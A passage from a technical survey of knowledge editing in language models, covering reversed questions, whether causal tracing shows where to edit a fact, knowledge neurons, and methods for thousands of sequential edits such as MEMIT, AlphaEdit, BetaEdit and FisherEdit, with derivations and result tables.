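BIRD adds several terms to the search for the target value. To strengthen the new fact, some push the sum of the subject's and relation's representations towards the new object's representation, and the sum of the new object's and reversed relation's representations towards the subject's. Others are meant to weaken the old fact. The idea comes from word vectors, where Paris minus France roughly equals London minus England. In the reverse direction, BIRD gains only one to three points on the yes-or-no questions and practically none on the open ones, though Ma and colleagues describe these results as "highly promising". The gains are probably small because BIRD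 changes only the value and still stores it under the subject's key, which a reverse question does not produce.

*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) states that all editing algorithms have this problem, and looks for a cause in how the model represents relations. In a bilinear representation, a relation acts roughly as a matrix between the vectors of two entities, and transposing the matrix reverses the relation. On this view, whether an edit carries over to the reverse question depends on both the editor and the model's internal structure.

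The largest reported improvement comes from *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026), which edited LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. These models fill in masked words using the text on both sides. In LLaDA, unlike in a GPT-type model, the vector for "Eiffel Tower" can therefore include information from the words that follow it. Guo and colleagues applied causal tracing with masked words in place of noise. They found that attention in the first layer carries the wording of the relation into the subject's position, and that the next eight feed-forward layers retrieve the fact using this combined key of subject and relation.

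Multi-View Edit derives two kinds of key from a single statement. For "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", it would first mask "Rome", take the key from the tower's name, and find a value that makes the model fill in "Rome". It would then mask only the tower's name, take the key from "Rome", and find a value that makes the model fill in the name. In both directions, it averages the keys over versions of the sentence with some of the relation's words masked, so that the edit depends less on the exact wording.

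On BAKE's reverse questions, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream. Guo and colleagues report gains of under three points for published editors for GPT-type models. The starting scores are far above the zero in Ma and colleagues' test, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

Multi-View Edit adds a second association instead of making one stored association work in both directions, much as Meng and colleagues said an editor would have to. An editor could try the same with ROME by making "Rome" the subject of another edit. But in a GPT-type model, the key at "Rome" depends only on the name and the text before it, and ROME averages it over random prefixes, so the new value would probably also affect sentences about Roman food or emperors. In LLaDA, the key for "Rome" also includes the wording of the relation, which gives the editor a way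 to distinguish a question about towers from one about emperors.

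## Whether locating a fact shows where to edit it

Meng and colleagues' account of where GPT-type models store facts rests on two findings. Causal tracing points to the middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject, and a ROME edit in one of those layers changes the fact. Concluding from this that the fact is stored there assumes that an edit works because it changes the place where the fact is stored. If so, each fact should be easiest to edit in the layers that tracing picks out for it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction and found that it did not hold.

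### Tracing and editing the same 652 facts

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, but Hase and colleagues examined each fact separately. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, many of them to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers, including the first and the last.

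This gave two numbers for each fact and layer. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns when five neighbouring feed-forward outputs are restored. The rewrite score measures the edit's success:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}$$

If an edit raises the probability of "Rome" from 2% to 90%, for example, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

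At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts that traced strongly to this layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% is weaker evidence than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from its failures at layer 28, which leaves little for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored edits on paraphrases and neighbouring facts, and when they used GPT-2 XL, the zsRE dataset, or a localisation method that sets activations to zero.

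They also changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the original task was to replace "Spain" with "Sweden". One variant lowers the probability of "Spain", and another raises it further. A third makes the model give the answer it gave in the corrupted run. The closest match to tracing, called fact forcing, adds noise to the university's name and edits the model to answer "Spain" anyway.

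Hase and colleagues tried all five tasks with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. The choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link was clearest when they used fine-tuning for fact forcing, but even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the trace to choose one.

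### How an edit can override a stored fact

Each layer adds to a running sum, so an edit can override a stored fact without changing the weights that hold it. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 5 points to the score for "Paris". If an edit makes layer 6 add 12 points to the score for "Rome", the model answers "Rome", even though the weights in layers 16 to 20 are unchanged. In a real model, the edit also changes the input to those layers, so their contributions shift too. ROME's search favours such edits because it adjusts the new value while the rest of the model runs as usual, and so compensates for whatever the later layers add.

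Hase and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they also point out that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it should matter where information enters the sum. They did not test the hypothesis.

The original inference relies on three properties of a layer being equivalent. A layer stores a fact if its weights hold the information. It is causally important if changing its activity changes the model's answer to a prompt. It is editable if some change to its weights produces the desired new answer. But a layer can have one of these properties without another. For instance, if a model stored a fact in two layers, disabling either one alone might not change the answer, so neither would look causally important.

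Causal tracing is evidence that a location in the model causally affects its recall of a fact, and ROME's success is evidence that editing weights there can change what the model recalls. Both could be true even if the fact were stored mainly elsewhere, so the claim that it is stored there requires separate evidence.

### Newer models and other ways to choose a layer

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, used a revised version of ROME to edit facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma3-12B. Using the best single layer for a whole dataset usually worked almost as well as using the best layer for each fact. On zsRE with Gemma3, efficacy was 97.6% with the single layer and nearly 100% with the best layer for each fact. The gap was wider on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, where the figures were 85.4% and 93.0%, but editing the layer identified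 by causal tracing reached only 68.2%.

The best layers to edit differed between models but were similar across datasets. This suggests that the right layer depends more on the model than on where a particular fact is stored, which is consistent with Hase and colleagues' result.

Datta and colleagues also propose a way to find a good layer without trying them all. For each layer $L$, they compute

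$$\sum_i \nabla_L \ell(\text{old answer}_i)^\top\, \nabla_L \ell(\text{new answer}_i)$$

where $\nabla_L \ell$ is the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to that layer's weights. The score is high when learning the old answer and learning the new one would change the layer in similar ways. On GPT-2 XL, the layers it chose had an overall score about 2% higher than those chosen by tracing. Tracing in turn did better than a random choice, so it can still help to find a useful layer for a model, even if it says little about individual facts.

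The choice of layer matters more for generalisation than for efficacy. On zsRE with Llama-2-7B, editing random layers reached 95.8% efficacy, and editing the layer chosen by the gradient method reached 96.3%. On paraphrases, which test generalisation, the figures were 81.2% and 89.9%.

The best layer to edit can vary between facts even when the choice of layer makes little difference. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) tested how well ROME edits made in English on Llama-3.1-8B match the change needed in other languages. For Hindi, the best layer ranged from 4 to 24 across 82 facts, and no single layer was best for more than 27 of them. But choosing the best layer for each fact reduced the mismatch only from 0.895 to 0.801.

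A result from models that take speech as input appears to favour tracing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. But these were average effects, and Meng and colleagues had also found that tracing and editing agreed on average. The result does not show that tracing a particular fact helps to edit it.

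Recent papers differ on whether to locate each fact before editing it. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) still chooses a layer for each fact, taking the one that responds most strongly to the prompt. For models that fill in masked words, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead tries every block of four consecutive layers on 500 facts and keeps the best.

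### Knowledge neurons and their critics

A more ambitious claim places each fact in a handful of neurons. Dai and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neurons" in 2022 and argued that two to five neurons were enough for a fact. They scored a neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value $\bar a$ and adding up the effect on the probability $P$ of the right answer:

$$\alpha = \bar a \int_0^1 P'(\gamma \bar a)\, d\gamma = P(\bar a) - P(0)$$

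The integral equals the drop in probability when only that neuron is switched off. The score therefore measures the neuron's causal importance, and concluding that the neuron stores the fact requires a further inference.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, one neuron stood out for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". By the usual measures, these grammatical patterns were about as concentrated as facts. Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that often comes before plural nouns but doesn't have to, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron therefore seems to track which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

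Changing such neurons also usually failed to change the model's answer. In grammar tests, it reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 1.7% and 47.9%, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge. Whether that is right depends partly on what counts as knowledge, but the results show that finding a few influential neurons is weak evidence of a stored fact.

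*Darkness Visible* (2026) goes further and argues that knowledge neurons direct information without storing it. It repeated Dai and colleagues' method on 20 prompts, and eight neurons each appeared in the results for at least 16 of them. If these neurons stored particular facts, they should have differed between a prompt about Paris and one about Jupiter. Switching off the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. The test is small and covers one layer, but the distinction is useful because editing a neuron can change a model's answer even if the fact is not stored there.

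Some neurons seem much more specific. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B tied to particular people or things. Reversing the sign of one made the model much worse at recalling facts about that entity but barely affected its recall of facts about others. The effect was weaker and less consistent in other models. Such a neuron also affects recall of many facts about the entity, so changing it would be a poor way to correct just one.

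### Editing about twenty neurons

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, tried to make neuron-level editing work with a method called FiNE. It scores each neuron by how much it directly adds to the old answer at the end of the prompt:

$$c_i = a_i\,(u_t \cdot v_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $v_i$ its outgoing weights and $u_t$ the vector that the model uses to score token $t$. For a question about an Indian actress's citizenship, the top neurons in GPT-J favoured words such as "Delhi" and "Mumbai". FiNE picks about 20 neurons per fact from all but the last few layers and adjusts only those neurons' outgoing weights. In Llama-2-7B it changes about 97,000 weights, while ROME changes 45 million.

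Pan and colleagues also replaced the chosen neurons with random ones and ran ROME without causal tracing. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B on a set of false facts. The last column shows how often the subject's other properties stayed the same.

| Method | Efficacy | With another name for the subject | Subject's other properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiNE | 99.9% | 89.8% | 92.6% |
| FiNE, random neurons | 98.9% | 73.9% | 89.4% |
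| ROME | 98.7% | 72.2% | 49.1% |
| ROME, no tracing | 96.8% | 70.2% | 62.9% |

FiNE protects the subject's other properties far better than ROME, but editing random neurons protects them almost as well. So choosing the right neurons can't explain most of this advantage, which may come from changing so few weights. The choice of neurons mainly helps when a prompt uses another name for the subject. It matters more in GPT-J, where efficacy fell to 85.6% with random neurons.

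Most of the neurons FiNE edits are in higher layers than the ones ROME edits, yet both methods change the model's answer. When Pan and colleagues restricted FiNE to a single layer of Llama-2-7B, efficacy was at least 99% at all five layers they tried, which ranged from layer 5 to layer 25.

The specificity test has a large gap because fewer than 1% of its prompts ask about a different subject. To change Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, FiNE would select neurons that favour "French", and the model may well use the same neurons for Montesquieu. If so, the edit could also change the model's answer about his mother tongue, with little effect on the specificity scores.

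### Editing where the model looks a fact up

Hase and colleagues suggested that understanding a model better may not show how to change it. Niu and colleagues disagree, arguing that editors should study the whole process that produces an answer, including attention. The best evidence for that view comes from Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. (This is Phillip Guo, not the Guo of *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*.)

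The components that look up a fact may differ from those that later extract it and turn it into an answer. Methods such as causal tracing measure effects on the final output, so they may be more likely to identify the extraction components. Editing those components could block one route to the old answer but leave the information available through other routes.

To find the lookup step, Guo and colleagues used 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. They took the layers where probe accuracy rose sharply to be where the model looks up the sport. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this approach, so they first identified the components that write the answer to the output, then the feed-forward layers that supply those components.

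The researchers then changed facts in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by fine-tuning only the chosen components, training the same number of parameters for lookup as for tracing. Edits guided by tracing were often no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Edits to the lookup layers did best when the question was changed to multiple choice, a format not used in the edit. For individual athletes, models edited this way gave the new answer over 40% more often than models edited by the other methods.

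Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the old answers after edits guided by tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes could still decode the old sport from the early layers almost perfectly after tracing-guided edits, but much less well after lookup edits. The probe result is slightly circular because Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose the layers, but the other two tests are not.

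These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who mainly tested whether the new answer appeared. Guo and colleagues tested whether the old answer could return, and the location of an edit may affect that even if it hardly affects whether the new answer appears. The advantage did not show up in every test, though. When the task was to change every player of one sport to golf, most methods did about equally well. On CounterFact, none of the edited models relearned the old facts, so that test could not distinguish between the methods.

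*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found in controlled experiments that removing knowledge does not require changing a strictly determined set of parameters. This undermines the case for looking for one correct location.

### A test with planted facts

Most of these studies have no independent record of where a model stores a fact, so checking one localisation method against another shows only whether they agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing in advance where the facts would be stored. They continued training OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, whom they divided into six groups. Each group's details could update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights.

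They then tested three methods for removing the details of half the groups. They measured precision as the probability that a weight storing those details showed a stronger sign of change than a weight that did not store them, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three, SimNPO, scored 0.515. AlphaEdit, which builds on ROME, was also close to chance. A method that was given the right weights scored 0.915.

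SimNPO nevertheless suppressed the addresses almost as well as the method that targeted the weights storing them. This is direct evidence that an editor can change a model's answers without singling out those weights. After further training on other people's details, however, the models leaked the fewest addresses when the editor had targeted those weights. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO was just as resistant to this leakage as the targeted method.

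The planted details are an artificial case because they sit in individual weights scattered at random through the model. An editing method that works on whole layers has little chance of singling them out, and ordinary training doesn't confine facts in this way. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that dense models may not store memories in a few places. They suggest controlling where the model stores sensitive data during training, so that nobody has to find it afterwards.

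## MEMIT, AlphaEdit and what happens after thousands of edits

ROME changes one fact at a time, but updating a model may require changing thousands. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* introduced MEMIT, which extends ROME's approach to many facts at once. MEMIT works well when all the facts are available together, but damage to the model accumulates if they arrive over time and the editor has to keep changing the same matrices.

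### One update for many facts

ROME forces the edited matrix to return the new value exactly. MEMIT instead looks for the best compromise between old and new associations. If the existing keys and values are the columns of $K_0$ and $V_0$, and the new ones are the columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$, it minimises

$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0 \rVert^2 + \lVert (W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2$$

The minimum satisfies

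$$(W+\Delta)(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top) = V_0K_0^\top + V_1K_1^\top$$

As in the derivation of ROME, the original matrix is assumed to satisfy $WK_0K_0^\top = V_0K_0^\top$. Subtracting this leaves

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

where $C_0 = K_0K_0^\top$ and each column of $R$ is the gap between a new value and the layer's current output. MEMIT estimates $C_0$ by averaging $kk^\top$ over sample text and multiplying by a constant, typically 15,000, which sets how strongly it protects the old associations.

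In the two-dimensional example used for ROME, $W$ was the identity matrix and the edit made the key $(1, 0)$ return $(0, 1)$. If $C_0$ is also the identity, the key returns $(0.5, 0.5)$ after a MEMIT edit, halfway between the old value and the target. A larger $C_0$ would leave the output closer to its old value.

MEMIT makes up for some of this shortfall by spreading the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first uses gradient descent to find the vector that the running sum should hold after layer 8, at the last token of the subject. It then edits layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap, layer 4 to close a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8, which it edits to close the rest. If every layer hit its target, each would contribute a sixth of the change. MEMIT measures the keys and the remaining gap again before editing each layer, so later layers can correct some of what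 earlier ones missed.

The table compares methods after 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, using results from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. MEMIT made all its edits in one pass, while ROME made them one after another.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| MEND | 15.7% | 18.5% | 83.0% |
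| ROME | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

ROME's CounterFact scores are what a broken model would get, since the benchmark only checks which of two answers is more probable and a model that outputs noise is right about half the time. On zsRE, where the model has to produce the answer itself, ROME's specificity fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. ROME worked well for up to 10 facts and began to degrade at 32. The fine-tuned model had high efficacy but could no longer write normal text, and MEND left the model almost unchanged.

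MEMIT lowered specificity by 9.8 points, or 10.8 points on the larger GPT-NeoX. Some kinds of fact, such as the sport an athlete plays, were harder to change than others. ROME generalised better than MEMIT for small numbers of facts, probably because it fits each new value exactly.

### How repeated edits add up

A later edit can partly undo an earlier one. After the ROME edit in the two-dimensional example, $(1, 0)$ returns $(0, 1)$, but the neighbouring key $(0.6, 0.8)$ returns $(0, 1.4)$ instead of itself. A second ROME edit can restore the neighbour, but it also changes the output for $(1, 0)$ to $(0.36, 0.64)$, undoing 36% of the first edit.

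Repeated edits also tend to increase the matrix's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The sum of 10,000 updates of equal size is 100 times as large as one update if they point in unrelated directions, and 10,000 times as large if they all point the same way. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* tracked an edited layer of Llama-3-8B and found that ROME and MEMIT greatly increased its norm and also increased its condition number, the ratio between the most and least that the matrix stretches a vector.

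That paper's remedy, MOSE, multiplies the matrix by a rotation (or reflection) instead of adding to it, which leaves both numbers unchanged. The paper reports that MOSE improves editing performance by 12% over existing methods and retains about 96% of the models' general abilities. But a stable norm alone does not protect what a layer has learned, since a random rotation would also keep the norm constant while scrambling every output. MOSE therefore needs a separate term that preserves the outputs for old keys.

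*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when ROME and MEMIT edits are made one at a time, the model first loses other facts gradually, and then its performance collapses. On GPT-J, ROME's efficacy stayed at 100% until the collapse, while specificity fell steadily, so checking whether each new answer appears gives little warning of the collapse. MEMIT missed some edits, but a single bad edit was less likely to disable the model than with ROME.

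### AlphaEdit's projection

In *AlphaEdit* (2024), Fang and colleagues tried to prevent this damage by allowing only updates that have no effect on existing keys. An update $\Delta$ leaves the output for every key in $K_0$ unchanged if $\Delta K_0 = 0$. To find such updates, AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. An eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is a direction that none of the existing keys use. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $U_0$, the matrix

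$$P = U_0U_0^\top$$

removes the part of a vector that lies in directions the existing keys do use. Since $PK_0 = 0$, any update of the form $\tilde\Delta P$ satisfies $\tilde\Delta PK_0 = 0$, however large it is. The directions that $P$ keeps form the null space.

AlphaEdit then looks for the best update of this form, $D = \tilde\Delta P$, by minimising

$$\lVert (W+D)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lVert DK_p\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert D\rVert^2$$

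The first term fits the new facts. The second protects earlier edits, whose keys are the columns of $K_p$, and the third penalises large updates. Setting the gradient to zero within the allowed directions gives

$$D\,(K_1K_1^\top P + K_pK_p^\top P + \lambda I) = RK_1^\top P$$

and multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracket gives the update.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose AlphaEdit has to protect $(0.6, 0.8)$ while it makes $(1, 0)$ return $(0, 1)$. The only direction at right angles to the protected key is $(0.8, -0.6)$, so

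$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

and $P$ turns the edited key into $(0.64, -0.48)$. To fit the new value exactly, with no penalty on size, AlphaEdit divides this by 0.64. The row factor of the update changes from ROME's $(1, 0)$ to $(1, -0.75)$:

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

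The edited key now returns $(0, 1)$, and $(0.6, 0.8)$ still returns itself. But the update is 25% larger than before, and $(0, 1)$, whose output ROME did not change, now returns $(0.75, 0.25)$.

The extra size depends on how similar the two keys are. If both have length 1 and their overlap is $c$, protecting one makes the update for the other $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times as large. This factor is 1.25 for an overlap of 0.6, 2.3 for 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. The facts that most need protection are those with keys most similar to the edited one, so protecting them increases the size of the update most.

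If AlphaEdit also had to protect $(0, 1)$, no edit would be possible, because two independent keys span the plane. A real layer has thousands of dimensions but many more keys than that. In GPT-2 XL a key has 6,400 entries, and the 100,000 sample keys that Meng and colleagues used for ROME would normally span all 6,400 dimensions, so AlphaEdit can find a null space only by treating small eigenvalues as zero.

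### Reproducing AlphaEdit

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (June 2026), Suresh and Hariharan repeated the original experiments with the official code and added newer models. They edited 2,000 CounterFact facts in each model, in batches of 100. Each pair of figures in the table gives the score before and after editing.

| Model | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
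| Llama3-8B | 7.80% → 99.25% | 10.58% → 93.40% | 89.48% → 68.96% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.10% → 99.50% | 24.45% → 94.60% | 78.05% → 66.05% |
| GPT-J | 15.70% → 99.80% | 18.10% → 96.05% | 83.41% → 75.70% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.20% → 97.45% | 13.63% → 90.92% | 87.14% → 66.46% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.65% → 99.80% | 18.77% → 88.78% | 84.01% → 79.97% |
| Gemma2-2B | 12.80% → 45.25% | 16.60% → 48.18% | 86.08% → 55.24% |
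| Phi3-3.8B | 46.35% → 48.85% | 44.98% → 49.95% | 54.46% → 49.70% |

The scores for the three original models, in the first three rows, closely match the published ones. Specificity on Llama3-8B fell by 20.5 points, although the projection is supposed to guarantee that existing knowledge stays untouched. Like ROME's $C$, the projection mainly protects directions that are common in the sample text, so it may give little protection to a rare neighbour such as Montesquieu.

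Suresh and Hariharan suggest that AlphaEdit fails on Gemma2 because this model rescales the feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the running sum, which AlphaEdit's calculation doesn't account for. Even before any edits, Phi3 could hardly distinguish true answers from false ones in this test, which suggests a fault in the set-up. Its result is therefore probably not evidence about editing.

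The edited models also produced incoherent text, which the scores above do not measure. Replacing the code's text generator fixed the problem for unedited models but not for edited ones, and Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the code or the editing caused the remaining incoherence.

Suresh and Hariharan then continued to 10,000 edits, well beyond the 3,000 in the original paper. They describe performance as stable up to 3,000 edits and declining after about 5,000. At 5,000, however, all four models they tested already had an efficacy of 48% to 49%, no better than chance. After 10,000 edits, Llama3.2-3B and GPT-2 XL were still at that level, but Llama3-8B had risen to 69.4% and GPT-J to 97.8%. Further editing seems unlikely to repair a broken model, and GPT-J kept most of its ability on other language tasks throughout, so the figures for 5,000 edits may come from a faulty run.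 Suresh and Hariharan leave the question open.

The loss of general ability is clearest in Llama3-8B, which was the most capable model before editing. Its score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 after 10,000 edits, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell from over 0.8 to under 0.1. XSTest mixes dangerous requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Llama3-8B's score on it held until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply, although none of the edits were meant to change what the model refuses. The single score doesn't show whether it began to refuse too little or too much.

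### BetaEdit and the leaking null space

Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, measured how well AlphaEdit's projection protects existing keys. (This is Bingqing Liu, not the Liu of Deja Vu or TEAL.) They point out that $K_0K_0^\top$ is typically full rank, so existing keys use every direction to some extent and the true null space contains only the zero vector. AlphaEdit treats eigenvalues below 0.02 as zero, so $PK_0$ is small but nonzero, and every edit slightly changes the outputs for existing keys.

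Suppose an existing key has a component of 0.1 in a direction that AlphaEdit treats as free. An edit that shifts outputs by 1 per unit in that direction shifts this key's output by 0.1. One such shift may be harmless, but 1,000 of them in the same direction add up to 100.

This leakage grew steadily over the course of 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B and was often larger under AlphaEdit than under MEMIT. MEMIT allows changes in every direction but penalises those that affect existing keys. AlphaEdit drops that penalty because an exact null space would make it unnecessary.

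BetaEdit restores the penalty. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to the matrix from which it computes the projection:

$$C^{(t)} = \lambda_1K_0K_0^\top + \sum_{i<t} K_iK_i^\top$$

New updates then avoid the main directions of both the original keys and earlier edits. Recomputing the projection is slow, so BetaEdit does it only once every 1,000 edits.

The next table shows efficacy on CounterFact when the editor changes one fact at a time. Unlike the original MEMIT, all three methods penalize changes to earlier edits.

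| Model and method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT with history | 99.3% | 87.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B, BetaEdit | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, MEMIT with history | 97.0% | 85.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, BetaEdit | 98.0% | 90.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT with history | 97.8% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
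| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
| GPT-J, BetaEdit | 98.8% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

These figures come from a stricter test than CounterFact's usual one. The new answer has to be the model's top prediction, so a broken model scores 0% instead of 50%. AlphaEdit's 95.9% on GPT-J after 5,000 edits is another reason to doubt the 48% that Suresh and Hariharan measured, though they edited in batches of 100.

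The specificity test is also stricter, because the model's first choice must be the correct answer about a neighbouring subject. Unedited Llama-3-8B passes only 21.8% of the time. After 10,000 BetaEdit edits, its score fell to 10.2%, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 14.0% to 3.8%. Liu and colleagues describe BetaEdit as still effective at this point. That is true of the new facts and of general ability (Llama-3-8B scored 57.4% on MMLU), but both models lost more than half of their correct answers about neighbouring subjects.

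BetaEdit also depends on every edit having a different subject, as in CounterFact. Changing both Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue and her birthplace requires two edits with nearly the same key but different values, and a least-squares update produces a value between them. Liu and colleagues tested a similar conflict by placing edits at the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is". Even with a penalty protecting earlier edits, efficacy on Llama-3-8B was 54.7% after 300 edits, and the model had collapsed by 2,000.

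### Projection or ordinary regularisation?

MEMIT with a record of earlier edits outlasted AlphaEdit on two of the three models, which raises the question of whether the projection helps at all. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, examined it directly. In one layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only a few dozen of the thousands of directions exceeded AlphaEdit's threshold. The projection removes only those, so $P$ is almost the identity matrix. Without it, the update is

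$$D = RK_1^\top\,(K_1K_1^\top + K_pK_p^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

This is MEMIT's formula with a multiple of the identity in place of $C_0$, plus the term that protects earlier edits.

Yang and colleagues ran AlphaEdit with and without the projection and got nearly the same efficacy, generalisation and specificity over most of the range of $\lambda$. Changing $\lambda$ made a much larger difference. The model collapsed at $10^{-5}$ and worked well at 10. When they lowered the threshold so that the projection removed more directions, specificity rose, but efficacy and generalisation fell sharply. This is what one would expect if the edits need some of the same directions as existing knowledge.

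FisherEdit drops the projection and penalises changes to some weights more than others:

$$\lambda\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2$$

$F_{ij}$ is the average squared gradient of the prediction loss with respect to a weight, measured on 1,000 MMLU questions. It is large when changing the weight would strongly affect the model's predictions. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 1,000 CounterFact edits. The middle row comes from a separate test in which every $F_{ij}$ was 1.

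| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.79% | 90.15% | 73.25% | 87.73% |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 99.90% | 91.02% | 72.22% | 87.71% |
| FisherEdit | 99.90% | 90.92% | 75.68% | 88.83% |

Penalising all weights equally works as well as AlphaEdit. FisherEdit's advantage is small, and about half of its gain in specificity over the equal penalty comes from the 1% of weights with the highest $F_{ij}$. When Yang and colleagues replaced those values with the median, specificity fell by 1.65 points. In one layer, the top 1% accounted for between 17% and 53% of the total $F_{ij}$, depending on the model. A few weights seem to matter much more than the rest for general behaviour, but this does not show that any particular fact depends on only a few weights.

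Yang and colleagues made only 1,000 edits, and a projection might matter more in longer sequences. On Llama-3-8B, BetaEdit collapsed by 5,000 edits when its projection did not cover earlier edits, but kept an efficacy of 89.0% when it did. But MEMIT with history, which has no projection, reached 87.1% in the same setting.

A later study from the same group as BetaEdit gives stronger evidence that a projection isn't needed, even over 10,000 edits. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, started from the observation that MEMIT can insert thousands of facts at once but fails when it inserts them one at a time. They derived a sequential update that gives the same matrix as a single batch. With equal weight on old and new keys, it is

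$$W_{j+1} = W_j + \big[r_{j+1} - (W_j - W_0)k_{j+1}\big]\,k_{j+1}^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}$$

Here $A_{j+1}$ is $K_0K_0^\top$ plus the sum of $kk^\top$ over all edits, including the new one. $r_{j+1}$ is the output change the new fact would need in the original model, and $(W_j - W_0)k_{j+1}$ is the change earlier edits have already made to the output for this key. Earlier history-aware methods do not subtract that second term, so they add each new change on top of the accumulated drift.

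Liu and colleagues also derived upper limits on how fast the weights can grow. If an editor ignores past edits, the limit rises in proportion to their number. With a penalty on changing past edits, each new update faces a larger matrix $A$. The size limit for update number $t$ is then roughly proportional to $1/t$, and the total grows like

$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots + \tfrac1t \approx \log t$$

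The batch-equivalent update has a fixed limit that doesn't depend on the number of edits.

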